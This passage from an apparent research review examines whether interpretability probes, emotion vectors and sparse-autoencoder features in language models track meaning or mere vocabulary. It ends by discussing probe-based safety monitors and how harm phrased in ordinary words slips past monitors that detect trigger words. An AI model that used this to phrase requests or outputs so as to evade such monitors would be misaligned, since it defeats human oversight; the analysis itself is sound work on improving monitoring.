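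### Vivid but neutral narratives

The emotional vignettes are more vivid than their neutral counterparts, so the probe might be detecting rich description. Keeman wrote 24 detailed, sensory but unemotional texts on subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and the calibration of a spectrometer. The probe classified none of them as emotional. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes.

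The gap is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it because the probe was fitted to the vignettes on which it scored 0.999 but not to the 24 new texts. A fair comparison would use vignettes left out of the fitting. Keeman reports the control only for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, the smallest of the instruction-tuned models.

The choice of subjects is a bigger limitation. The new texts deliberately have no human stakes, relationships, urgency or danger, so they also lack most of the vocabulary of the emotional vignettes. A probe that responded to words about families, illness and betrayal would give them low scores too. The control is evidence that the probe doesn't just detect vivid prose, but it doesn't rule out that the probe detects situational words. A description of a florist's ordinary morning preparing funeral wreaths would be a harder test, because it would contain the vocabulary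 of grief without a grieving character.

The probe's scores in the lowest layer suggest that vocabulary plays some part. The 24 neutral texts averaged 0.32 there, and some scored above 0.5. Keeman attributes this to word overlap with emotional text, which the later layers resolve. By layer 10 the average had fallen to 0.04. It is unclear how much of this drop reflects an understanding of the scenes, because later layers may also represent the relevant words more distinctly.

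### AIPsy-Affect and its matched pairs

In April 2026, a month after the first study, Keeman released AIPsy-Affect, a set of 480 texts that includes the original vignettes. It has 192 emotional vignettes, 192 matched neutral texts, 48 vignettes of moderate intensity and 48 vivid neutral narratives. The emotional vignettes cover the same eight emotions in six kinds of situation, with four vignettes for each combination. Having more situations helps researchers distinguish a feature for rage from one for financial betrayal.

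A vignette about rage may not contain "furious", any close synonym, or a phrase such as "lost his temper". Its neutral partner keeps the characters, setting, objects and approximate length but removes the reason for the rage. In one pair, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund and sees that his brother has emptied the account. In the neutral version, the account has grown by 4%.

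As with the polite rewrites in ParaDetox, what a probe learns from these pairs depends on the edit. The original texts contain no emotion names, so a probe cannot learn from the removal of such names. This guarantee is useful but narrow, because changing a theft into a routine deposit still requires changing words, and a probe may learn those words.

Keeman checked the texts with three existing tools. VADER scores sentiment using a list of rated words and simple rules. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links about 14,000 words to emotions. The third is DistilRoBERTa, a small transformer fine-tuned to classify the emotions in Reddit comments.

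According to the NRC lexicon, the emotional vignettes contain slightly fewer emotion-related words than the neutral texts (6.0% against 7.1%). The transformer still gave the emotional vignettes a higher average probability of being emotional (0.44 against 0.24). But it named the right emotion in only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% of the texts that contain emotion words. Random guessing among its seven classes would be right 14.3% of the time. The transformer can score below chance because one of the classes is "neutral", which is always wrong for these vignettes, and it gave that class more than half of its probability on average.

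### Is keyword spotting ruled out?

Keeman writes that the first study falsifies "the keyword-spotting hypothesis". This is right if "keyword" means a word that names an emotion, since the texts contain none, but the study doesn't establish it for a broader definition that includes "died", "death" and other words that are common in emotional situations and rare elsewhere.

VADER shows that such words separate the two classes to some extent. It rated the emotional vignettes more negatively than the neutral texts, with p ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The p-value shows that the difference is unlikely to be chance, but not how large it is. The test statistic U that Keeman reports can be converted to an AUROC by dividing it by the number of possible pairings between the 192 emotional and 192 neutral texts:

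AUROC = U / (n₁ × n₂)

VADER gives the emotional vignette the higher sentiment score in 11,500.5 of 36,864 pairings (31%) and the lower one in 69%, so a classifier that labels the more negative text as emotional has an AUROC of 0.69. The same calculation for the transformer gives 27,032 / 36,864 = 0.73. VADER, a word list that nobody adapted to these texts, does almost as well as the transformer, which reads whole sentences.

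Keeman replies that none of the 441 strongly rated words VADER found is the name of an emotion. The most frequent were "hand" and "block", and "died" and "death" occurred eight times each. VADER also rated several positive emotions as negative, so it was not identifying the intended emotions. Both points are correct, but they concern only whether the texts name emotions and whether VADER can identify them. A classifier can separate emotional texts from neutral ones just by detecting more negative words, and VADER's average negative score was about three times as high for the emotional texts (0.031 against 0.011).

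A fixed list is also a weak baseline, because it covers only the words its makers thought of. A bag-of-words model trained on some of the vignettes could learn whichever words separate the classes in this collection, perhaps "signature" and "withdrawal" for one class and "spreadsheet" for the other. Neither of the two studies reports such a model. The texts are public, so the test would be easy to run. Preferably, the split would keep both members of a pair, and all vignettes about the same kind of situation, together in either the training set or the test set.

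If the vignettes are split randomly, a probe can recognise grief after a death because it was trained on other vignettes about death. ToxiGen's groups create the same problem. Keeman tested for this by checking whether vignettes with the same emotion but different topics have more similar activations than vignettes with different emotions. None of the 48 tests, one for each combination of emotion and model, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, the sample gave only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the observed size, so the result leaves open whether the models represent topic instead of emotion.

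Keeman alone designed both studies and wrote all the vignettes and their neutral counterparts, without an independent panel of readers. If Keeman tends to write emotional scenes in short, broken sentences and neutral ones in a procedural style, a probe could learn that difference in style. Keeman acknowledges this limitation and plans a version by several clinicians.

Removing more words would not solve the problem, because a writer can only convey a situation through words associated with it. A better test would change the situation while keeping the words almost the same.

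### Anthropic's emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues created such a test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using directions they call emotion vectors. For each of 171 emotion words, they asked the model for 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

The researchers averaged each story's residual-stream activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all emotions. This procedure is a variant of the difference-in-means method.

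To clean the vectors, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral conversations and found the directions in which its activations varied most. They took enough of these directions to account for half of the variation and removed them from every emotion vector. This reduces the influence of differences unrelated to emotion, though they say some confounds probably remain. Most of their analyses used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

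They first tested the vectors on 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one about a child's first steps and another about an eviction notice. The vector for the intended emotion responded strongly in each case. However, some messages contain other words for feelings. The one meant to evoke guilt, about a forgotten birthday, ends with "I feel terrible", and the one meant to evoke love contains "grateful".

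The vectors also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and rated the activities using Elo, the system used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The model answers with the letter A or B, so the vectors are not just making it produce emotional words. But adding the vector may work like inserting the word "blissful" into the description, which would also make the activity more attractive, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vectors represent words or concepts.

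### What averaged word vectors recover

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) comes closest to the missing baseline. It applied the method for finding emotion vectors to static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. In static word vectors, each word has one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that occur near it. Each story was represented by the average of its word vectors, which contains no information about word order or context.

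The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication. A different model wrote these stories under the same ban on emotion words. On topics left out of the fitting, the averaged vectors separated each emotion from the other 11 with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the set of word vectors. Their accuracy in choosing among all 12 emotions was 41% to 51%, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one.

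Even directions computed only from an emotion's name reached an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. A direction based on the static vector for "grief" separates stories about grief from others, even when they never contain the word, because they contain many of the words that writers use near "grief". Such word associations alone could probably account for a substantial part of the success of probes fitted to texts with emotion words, which scored 0.81 to 0.94 on Keeman's vignettes. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, however, because the texts and emotions differ.

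In a further test on Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form lowered the AUROC by only about one point. Excluding emotion words therefore removes little of the information that vocabulary provides.

Barenholtz's study shows that a method can recognise an unnamed emotion in a story without combining words into the meaning of a sentence. Averaged word vectors are unlikely, however, to detect a difference in emotion between two texts that differ only in a number. The results do not show that emotion vectors are lexical features, because a direction that adds up weak evidence from thousands of associated words is much broader than a feature for "furious" and its variants, and is partway to a concept. Barenholtz did not test Keeman's vignettes or Anthropic's original stories, so the language models' advantage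 on those texts is unknown.

### The Tylenol test

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote message templates in which only a number changes, making the situation more or less alarming. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and the dose ranges from safe to dangerous. The emotion vectors responded to the level of danger.

They examined another version layer by layer. The user feels great, reports that the pain has gone after taking either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear difference between the two messages. In the late layers, the vector for "terrified" becomes more active for the larger dose, and the difference is largest at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model replies.

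This is stronger evidence than the vignettes provide. Neither "1" nor "8" is an emotional word, and the messages are otherwise identical. Most of the evaluative words are cheerful, so adding up their polarity would suggest a happy message. To respond as it did, the model had to combine the number with the name of the drug. A feature for large numbers could pass this template, so it is important that the researchers used several.

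The test does not rule out that the model has only learned to associate high doses of Tylenol with overdose warnings, without assessing the situation more generally. Testing messages about 8,000 mg taken over several weeks, or 8,000 mg of a harmless substance, would help distinguish these possibilities. The layer-by-layer result also comes from one model and one scenario. The difference peaks just before the reply, so it may partly reflect the warning the model is about to give, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the vector was already more active within the user's message.

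### How early and late layers differ

Other examples follow the same pattern. In one, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The early layers differ between the two versions mainly at "hard" and "good". The late layers still differ during the description of the party, so they have carried the earlier context into the identical text. When a message describes two people with different feelings, the early layers respond at the emotion words. When the message refers back to one of the people, the late layers respond again with that person's emotion.

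Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers encode the emotional associations of words and later layers the emotion relevant to what comes next. Keeman's probes for separating emotional vignettes from neutral ones reached their maximum between layers 3 and 6, within the first 9% to 38% of each model. Keeman takes this as a sign of robust detection. But if models integrate context mainly in later layers, we would also expect a probe that relies on situational words to score perfectly at layer 3 of 32.

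The vectors reflect the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase rather than a character's lasting mood. Their activity at the colon before the reply correlates with the emotion in the model's response at r = 0.87, compared with r = 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message. Measuring their activity at the colon would therefore provide more information about the coming reply than about how the user feels.

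The researchers also tried to build a probe for lasting emotional states, using conversations in which characters sometimes hide what they feel. On unseen conversations of the same kind, it identified the hidden emotion out of 15 possibilities 76% of the time. On ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably overfitted. Probes with near-perfect scores on one author's vignettes may also have overfitted, and testing them on other texts would help show whether they have.

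### Replications on open models

Two groups have repeated parts of Anthropic's analysis on open models, both focusing on how the emotion vectors relate to one another. In Claude, the 171 vectors vary most along a direction that corresponds to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and correlates with human ratings at r = 0.81. The direction with the second most variation corresponds to arousal, or how intense an emotion is, and correlates with human ratings at r = 0.66.

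In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) generated 205,200 new stories and ran them through Gemma-2-27B, a model without instruction tuning. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because it appeared as a clear second direction only in later layers and with the full set of emotions.

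The study also applied the same method to the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them. Barenholtz did something similar with static word vectors, but these vectors come from the language model itself. Valence already correlated with human ratings at 0.48, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Arousal correlated at only 0.18. Much of the similarity between related emotions therefore exists at the level of single words, so it is weak evidence that a model represents emotions beyond vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this and treated the arrangement of the vectors as a sanity check. Arousal is more informative because the layers seem to construct most of it.

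Hollowell then searched 47,274 ordinary documents for the passages that activated each vector most. Among the top 20 documents for each of the 171 emotions, only 148 of 3,420 contained the exact emotion word, and the word was the point of highest activation in just nine of those. This is good evidence that the vectors do not simply detect the emotion's name, although the count excludes other forms of the word. It does not show that the peaks mark the emotion, because for more than half of the vectors the strongest token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The 16 vectors for kinds of fear also shared most of their peaks, so in ordinary text they behaved like one detector for racing hearts and similar signs of panic.

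Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion. In Apertus, the valence correlation was near zero for the first half of the network, then rose sharply, peaking at 0.76. In Gemma, it peaked at 0.83 before the middle of the network and then collapsed, although the overall arrangement of the vectors stayed similar. A rule such as "early layers hold words and late layers hold meaning" may therefore not transfer from Claude to other models.

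The correlation for arousal depended on which model had written the stories. With stories by Gemma, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma, but with stories by Apertus it did not exceed 0.21 in either model. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues to intensity, such as physical reactions. If so, the vectors partly reflect how a particular writer expresses emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had warned that story-based vectors may favour stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion.

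Neither replication changed the activations to see whether the models use these directions. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two small Qwen2.5 models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, but their eight emotion directions came from Reddit comments, many of which name emotions. When the models classified tweets as positive or negative, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions that changed the activations by the same amount. The difference was 2.4 percentage points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. On film reviews, the differences were about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues note that the effect may come from sentiment information that the emotion directions share with other directions. No comparable test on an open model seems to have used texts without emotion words.

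## Why word features are easy to find

Researchers who look for toxicity, sentiment or emotion inside a language model usually find features for particular words first. The two toxicity features in Gemma-2-2B respond to slurs and swear words, and in Gemma-2-27B related emotions have similar vectors even before the first layer. One explanation is that language models represent little beyond words, but the search also favours words at every stage, from the way a transformer carries information forward to the way researchers name the features they find.

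### Word identity across the layers

Because the residual stream is a running total, a probe with direction θ at layer L computes

θ·x_L = θ·e + θ·u₁ + θ·u₂ + … + θ·u_L

where e is the token's embedding (its starting vector, from a table with one entry for each vocabulary item) and each u is what one layer added. The word itself therefore contributes θ·e to the score at every layer, unless later layers cancel it.

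In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested how much information about a word's identity remains at each layer of 25 models in six languages. They trained linear classifiers to predict the word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") from the residual-stream vector at that word. In English, accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth. It fell most in encoder models such as BERT, more gradually in small decoders (including Gemma-2-2B), and least in large decoders. In Turkish, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.25. Part of the decline may reflect the difficulty of the task, since the classifiers had to choose among thousands of words and made most of their errors on rare ones.

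Li and Subramani also fitted classifiers to the outputs of the attention blocks. In the middle layers, their accuracy was only about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the residual stream. The word therefore seems to persist mainly because the residual stream preserves it, rather than because attention keeps supplying it.

As a control, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same classifiers to predict it. The classifiers predicted these labels about as accurately as the real dictionary forms. Li and Subramani conclude that the early accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations rather than a structured representation of words. This is a concern for toxicity probes, because a classifier that can learn an arbitrary label for each word form can also learn an arbitrary score for each swear word.

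Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared the influence of shared words with that of shared meaning. Their test uses three sentences. The anchor might be "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes". The paraphrase has the same meaning in different words ("Individuals are positioned close to a table …"), and the distractor repeats the anchor except that the boxes are closed. A layer passes if the anchor a and the paraphrase p are closer to each other than either is to the distractor q:

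d(a, p) < min{d(a, q), d(p, q)}

If the three distances were in random order, a layer would pass a third of the time. The researchers used 4,752 image captions like these and 125,000 triplets built from factual statements. In the factual triplets, the distractor names a different person or place.

In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, shared words caused errors at every depth. The errors became less common in the upper layers but remained frequent on the captions. Instruction tuning helped only in the second half of the network. Two models trained to place similar sentences close together were nearly perfect on the factual statements, but still struggled with captions that differed only in an attribute or a relation, such as whether a motorcycle was parked inside or outside a building.

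Despite these errors, the activations could still encode the difference between open and closed boxes. The distance between two vectors depends on all their entries, while a probe uses a single direction. A small but consistent difference along that direction could let a probe classify every caption correctly, even though the paraphrase's wording moves its vector much further from the anchor's.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the exact token at each position. The probes did very well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle of the network, and somewhat better after that, before declining near the output. Li and Subramani, who predict a word's dictionary form instead, report a decline with depth and no such recovery. Rizwan and colleagues' probes also have to map each activation back to the model's own embedding table, so they can miss a word that the model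 has encoded in another form. Both studies find word identity easiest to read in the early layers.

The errors caused by shared words were most common around the middle layers where the exact token was hardest to identify, so a word still has influence after its exact identity is lost. A vector might no longer distinguish "idiot" from "moron" but still show that the word was an insult, which is enough for a toxicity probe.

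Shared words also influence tools built on activations. BERTScore evaluates a summary by comparing its activations with those of a reference text. Rizwan and colleagues used it to score correct summaries and texts that shared many words with the source but did not summarise it. In 64% of cases, the text that was not a summary scored at least as high as the correct summary.

### Simple features take up more room

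A model can represent two features equally reliably even when one takes up much more of its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated this with small networks in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. One network received 32 binary inputs and had two tasks. The easy task was to report the value of a single input, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two answers were statistically independent, and the network learned to give both perfectly on new examples.

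Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each answer explained (R²). The easy answer explained far more than the hard one. When they plotted the two directions of greatest variation, the activations formed two clusters that differed only in the easy answer. When they kept only those two directions, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but its hard answers stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

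But the hard answer had its own direction. Moving the activations along that direction reversed the network's hard answers without affecting the easy ones, and this took a smaller shift than reversing the easy answers did. The amount of variation a feature explains is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy answer first. Teaching it the hard answer first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Properties present in 10% of the examples also took up less of the activations than equally difficult ones present in half.

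If "contains a swear word" is easier to learn than "is an insult", a plot of a model's activations might show only which texts contain swear words. However, the bias towards easy features has exceptions. One type of image network devoted more of its representation to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn. In transformers trained on sentences generated from a small English grammar, sentence structure dominated the encoder's representations. Near the output, these transformers devoted much more of their representation to which noun filled a role than to whether the noun was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the choice of noun has more possible answers. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of items, while "toxic or not" has two values, so the same effect would favour words. But all of these networks learned to answer explicit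 questions, and none was a language model trained on ordinary text.

### A probe's score as a sum over words

Word features are also easy to find because the labels correlate with vocabulary. In most labelled datasets, toxic texts contain more offensive words than harmless texts do, and a linear probe uses this correlation to score individual words.

Suppose a probe uses the average activation of a text, as the probes of Waldis and colleagues do. If the text has T tokens with activations h₁ to h_T, its score is

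θ·x̄ = θ·(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T = (θ·h₁ + θ·h₂ + … + θ·h_T) / T

The probe therefore scores each token separately and averages the scores. Before the first layer, each h is just a word's embedding (ignoring positional information), so the probe is exactly a bag-of-words classifier.

For a difference-in-means probe at this point, we can also see where the word scores come from. Let p⁺(w) be the average share of a toxic text made up by the word w, and p⁻(w) the same share for harmless texts. Then

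θ = Σ_w [p⁺(w) − p⁻(w)] e_w

If the embeddings of different words had equal length and were at right angles, a word's score would be proportional to its share of the words in the toxic half minus its share in the non-toxic half. "Idiots" would get a positive score, as would any harmless word that happens to be more common in the toxic half. If annotators often replace "some idiots" with "some people", as in ParaDetox, "people" would get a negative score. Real embeddings overlap, so "cretin" could get part of the score of "idiot" even if it never occurs in the training set.

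One strong word can then outweigh a whole sentence. In this invented example, the probe flags texts with an average score above 0.5:

| | Nobody | thinks | you | are | an | idiot | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 1.0 |

The probe flags the sentence although it contains no insult, because "Nobody" can only add its fixed score, like "not" in the film reviews.

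In later layers, the activation at "idiot" can include information from "Nobody", so its score can depend on context. If the other scores stay the same, the layers would have to reduce it from 7 to below 4 for the sentence to pass. They may do so, as Tigges and colleagues found for negated words such as "fail". But a change in the activation lowers the score only if it occurs along θ, and a training set with few harmless uses of "idiot" does little to turn θ towards a direction that separates those uses from insults.

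Averaging also makes the result depend on the text's length. If all the other words score −0.1 each, one "idiot" is enough to flag a text of up to 11 words but not a 12-word text.

The probes of Palit and colleagues use only the last token, but a similar sum applies. An attention block adds to the last token's vector a weighted sum of information from the token itself and the earlier ones:

contribution to the score = Σ_t α_t (θ·M h_t)

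α_t is the attention to token t, and M is a fixed matrix that determines what the block copies. For simplicity, the formula shows a single attention head. The attention weights take the place of 1/T, so a swear word that attracts strong attention can count for much more than its share of the text.

The ease of finding word features matters because probes may rely on words even when meaning predicts the labels equally well. Lampinen and colleagues tested a similar choice by training classifiers on the activations of their networks, using labels that the easy and hard answers predicted equally well. They then tested the classifiers on examples where the two answers disagreed. The classifiers relied on both answers equally when both predicted the label only weakly, but relied much more on the easy one when both were highly predictive. A dataset in which nearly all toxic texts and almost no harmless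 ones contain offensive words resembles the second case.

### What a sparse dictionary keeps

The most common tool for finding sparse features is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation x by a sum x̂ of a few learned directions. In its classic form, it learns these directions by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the f's are the strengths of the features. The first term penalises errors of reconstruction and the second penalises activity. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the squared error favours whatever varies most in the activations, so any bias towards simple features carries over into the dictionary.

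The training procedure also treats every token separately. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that this rewards surface details alongside meaning. Each activation contains traces of its own word, so the dictionary has to account for words at every position. Training also favors features that are active often. A feature that reduces the squared error by 4 at one token in 100 lowers the average error by 0.04. The same reduction at one token in 100,000 lowers the average by only 0.00004, so there is little benefit to including a feature for it.

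The penalty on activity is a separate cause. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe an activation with two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The first part is a stable cue, such as the word "wait" in step-by-step reasoning, and always lies along the direction v₁. The second part, g, represents everything else about the reasoning. It varies from text to text and spreads over k − 1 other directions.

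Even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, the penalty reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1, g spreads over 100 directions, and λ is 0.6. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.7, so the cue keeps 49% of its squared length. The coefficients of the other part are typically around 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.3, and nearly all of them become zero. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length that remains is at most

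b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

In this example, u is 3 and the bound is 0.3%. The two parts were equally large on average, but the dictionary keeps about half of one and almost none of the other.

The result depends on the assumption that the meaning has no stable direction of its own. If all insults share a direction, whatever their wording, that direction can survive just as the cue does. Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction that is at least partly shared in this way. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how autoencoders learn.

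Linear methods may also fail to separate concepts that a model represents linearly. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by adding them together. A nonlinear method can then recover the active concepts from far fewer dimensions than a linear one. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, they calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304, between the two. These figures are only orders of magnitude because they omit unknown constants in the formulas. They also apply to recovering all concepts at once, so a strong feature may still be easy to read when weak ones are not.

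Sparse autoencoders are nonlinear, but in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' controlled experiments, many of the directions they learned were substantially wrong. Replacing the encoder with a better procedure for choosing the active features did not fix this when the learned directions were kept the same. A concept feature may therefore be missing because the autoencoder learned a poor dictionary of directions.

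### Dictionaries trained on random models

A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so features found in it cannot reflect learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

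Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama-3.1-70B describe each one from examples that activated it. The same model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions scored similarly for trained and random versions of the model, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the descriptions then performed near chance. A consistent vector for each word seems to be enough to produce features that a language model can describe.

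The features themselves differed between the two versions. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ_w p(w) log p(w)

where p(w) is the share of the activity that falls on token w. H is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. In the random models it stayed low, so most features responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models it rose with depth. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find features that are less tied to single words when the model has them, at least in later layers. But a clear description and a high score are no evidence of such a feature, because a random model can produce both.

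Even the role of a simple word feature may depend on the dictionary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studies features that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants. Removing such a feature destroyed the model's prediction of that token with one family of autoencoders, but with another family on the same model, other features took over almost immediately. The two toxicity features come from a single transcoder, so another dictionary might divide the same computation differently.

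### How features get their names

In the strongly activating texts from which researchers usually name a feature, a repeated word is the easiest pattern to notice.

A feature might respond to contempt with a strength of 5, or 8 if the text also contains "idiot". If 50 of 1,000 contemptuous passages contain the word, the 20 strongest examples will all contain it, and a researcher will probably name the feature after it. That name wouldn't fit the other 95% of the passages that activate the feature. The conflicting descriptions of L0/F4345, as a detector of slurs and as a marker of film-review language, show how much a name can depend on which texts a researcher looks at.

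A feature that responds to a word may also respond to descriptions of what the word means. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained autoencoders on texts that describe classes of animals without naming the class. It then compared the 32 features most active on the class's name with the 32 most often active on the descriptions. The two sets shared 22 features for birds, 23 for fish, 25 for reptiles and 15 for mammals. Some of the shared features may be active on almost any text about animals. Measuring the overlap between, for example, the word "fish" and descriptions of birds would help check this. Still, a researcher who saw one of the shared features respond to "bird" could easily mistake it for a purely lexical one.

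How researchers count features can also hide meaning. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that recording only whether a feature is present discards its strength. Suppose 40 features are active in all texts but each is 0.1 stronger in toxic ones, and each adds its strength to the probe score. Together they raise the score by 4, but the classes would look identical if only presence were recorded. A swear-word feature that is absent from harmless texts and has a strength of 4 in toxic ones raises the score by the same amount, but its presence alone would perfectly predict toxicity.

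Palit and colleagues' results for truthfulness may be an example. The dataset includes false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". One of the most informative features, L9/F2578, responds strongly to the names of cities and countries, and they interpret it as sensitive to geographic mismatches. But "Berlin" is correct in a statement about Germany, so a feature that detects only place names cannot separate true statements from false ones. Either the false statements mention places more often than the true ones, or the probe uses information that the presence of this feature does not capture. In both cases, the analysis returned a word feature for truthfulness, even though a list of words cannot define truthfulness.

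### Supposed reasoning features

Bias in naming can also work the other way, when researchers give a word feature an abstract name. Researchers commonly look for "reasoning features" by picking features that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Ma and colleagues did this for six models, then tested whether the 100 best candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset really responded to reasoning.

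Ma and colleagues first identified the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly. They then inserted three of the words, two two-word phrases or one three-word phrase into 64-token passages of ordinary web text, sometimes with the words that usually come before them. If a feature detects reasoning, a few scattered words should not activate it much. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations with and without the insertions, divided by their typical spread.

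Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active. These percentages include effects as small as d = 0.2, and they are higher because Ma and colleagues counted the largest effect among several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations covering two Gemma-3 models and a distilled DeepSeek model, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8).

For features that did not respond to inserted words, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to write two kinds of counterexample: texts that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 features examined this way qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test is demanding, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also made the final judgement. Since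 no feature passed, it is unclear whether even a good concept feature could.

Palit and colleagues found a similar result with their reasoning probe. A feature in layer 11 appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts but in none of the graphs for questions that only required recalling a fact. The feature responds to choices such as "formal or casual", so it probably identifies a type of question rather than the reasoning needed to answer it.

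The method needs care when researchers apply it to toxicity. Inserting a slur into an encyclopedia article may make the article offensive, whereas inserting "wait" doesn't turn it into an example of reasoning. A feature for toxic meaning could therefore activate correctly after the slur is inserted, because the article's meaning has changed.

### What finding words first implies

These biases limit what researchers can infer when a search finds word features first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we initially consider it equally likely that a model represents toxicity only through word features and that it also has an abstract representation. If the model has only word features, the search will always find them first. If the search also finds them first 95% of the time when there is an abstract representation, this result raises the probability that the model has only word features from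 50% to just 51%. If that rate were 50% instead of 95%, the same result would raise the probability to 67%. Finding word features first is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an abstract representation when the tools are biased towards words.

Word features can still be important. *Representation biases* (2025) notes that easily discovered features play a causal role in a model's behaviour. But researchers may overlook weakly represented features unless they know in advance what to look for, so a general search for the strongest features is a poor way to show that a model has no representation of hostile meaning.

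Evidence that such a representation exists has to come from experiments in which vocabulary cannot explain the result, rather than from the biases. One such experiment uses Tylenol messages that differ only in the dose.

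## What goes wrong when a monitor detects words

A probe that depends on vocabulary will still do so when a developer uses it as a monitor. Such a probe can lead researchers to a wrong conclusion about a model, and in a product it can block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. The most direct study of this problem tests the same kind of classifier on harmful requests to chatbots rather than on toxicity.

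### What a probe-based monitor does

A probe-based monitor computes a score from a model's activations while the model processes a prompt or writes a reply. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the exchange, alert a person, or pass the exchange to a slower and more accurate classifier. The main alternative is a second language model that checks every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that this could double the cost of running a model if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations the first model has already computed.

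Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate the saving for Google's Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on all L layers of the largest one, with d entries per layer, needs one multiplication and one addition for each entry:

2Ld = 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

Running even a small Gemma model with four billion parameters as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

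A monitor that detects words raises false alarms on harmless text that contains a trigger word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also misses harm phrased in ordinary words, such as a question about how to make sure a former partner can't leave the house. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because a user can complain about a refusal, but a miss usually leaves no trace unless somebody discovers the harm another way. A developer who relies on complaints will learn mostly about the false alarms.

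### High accuracy that disappears on new datasets

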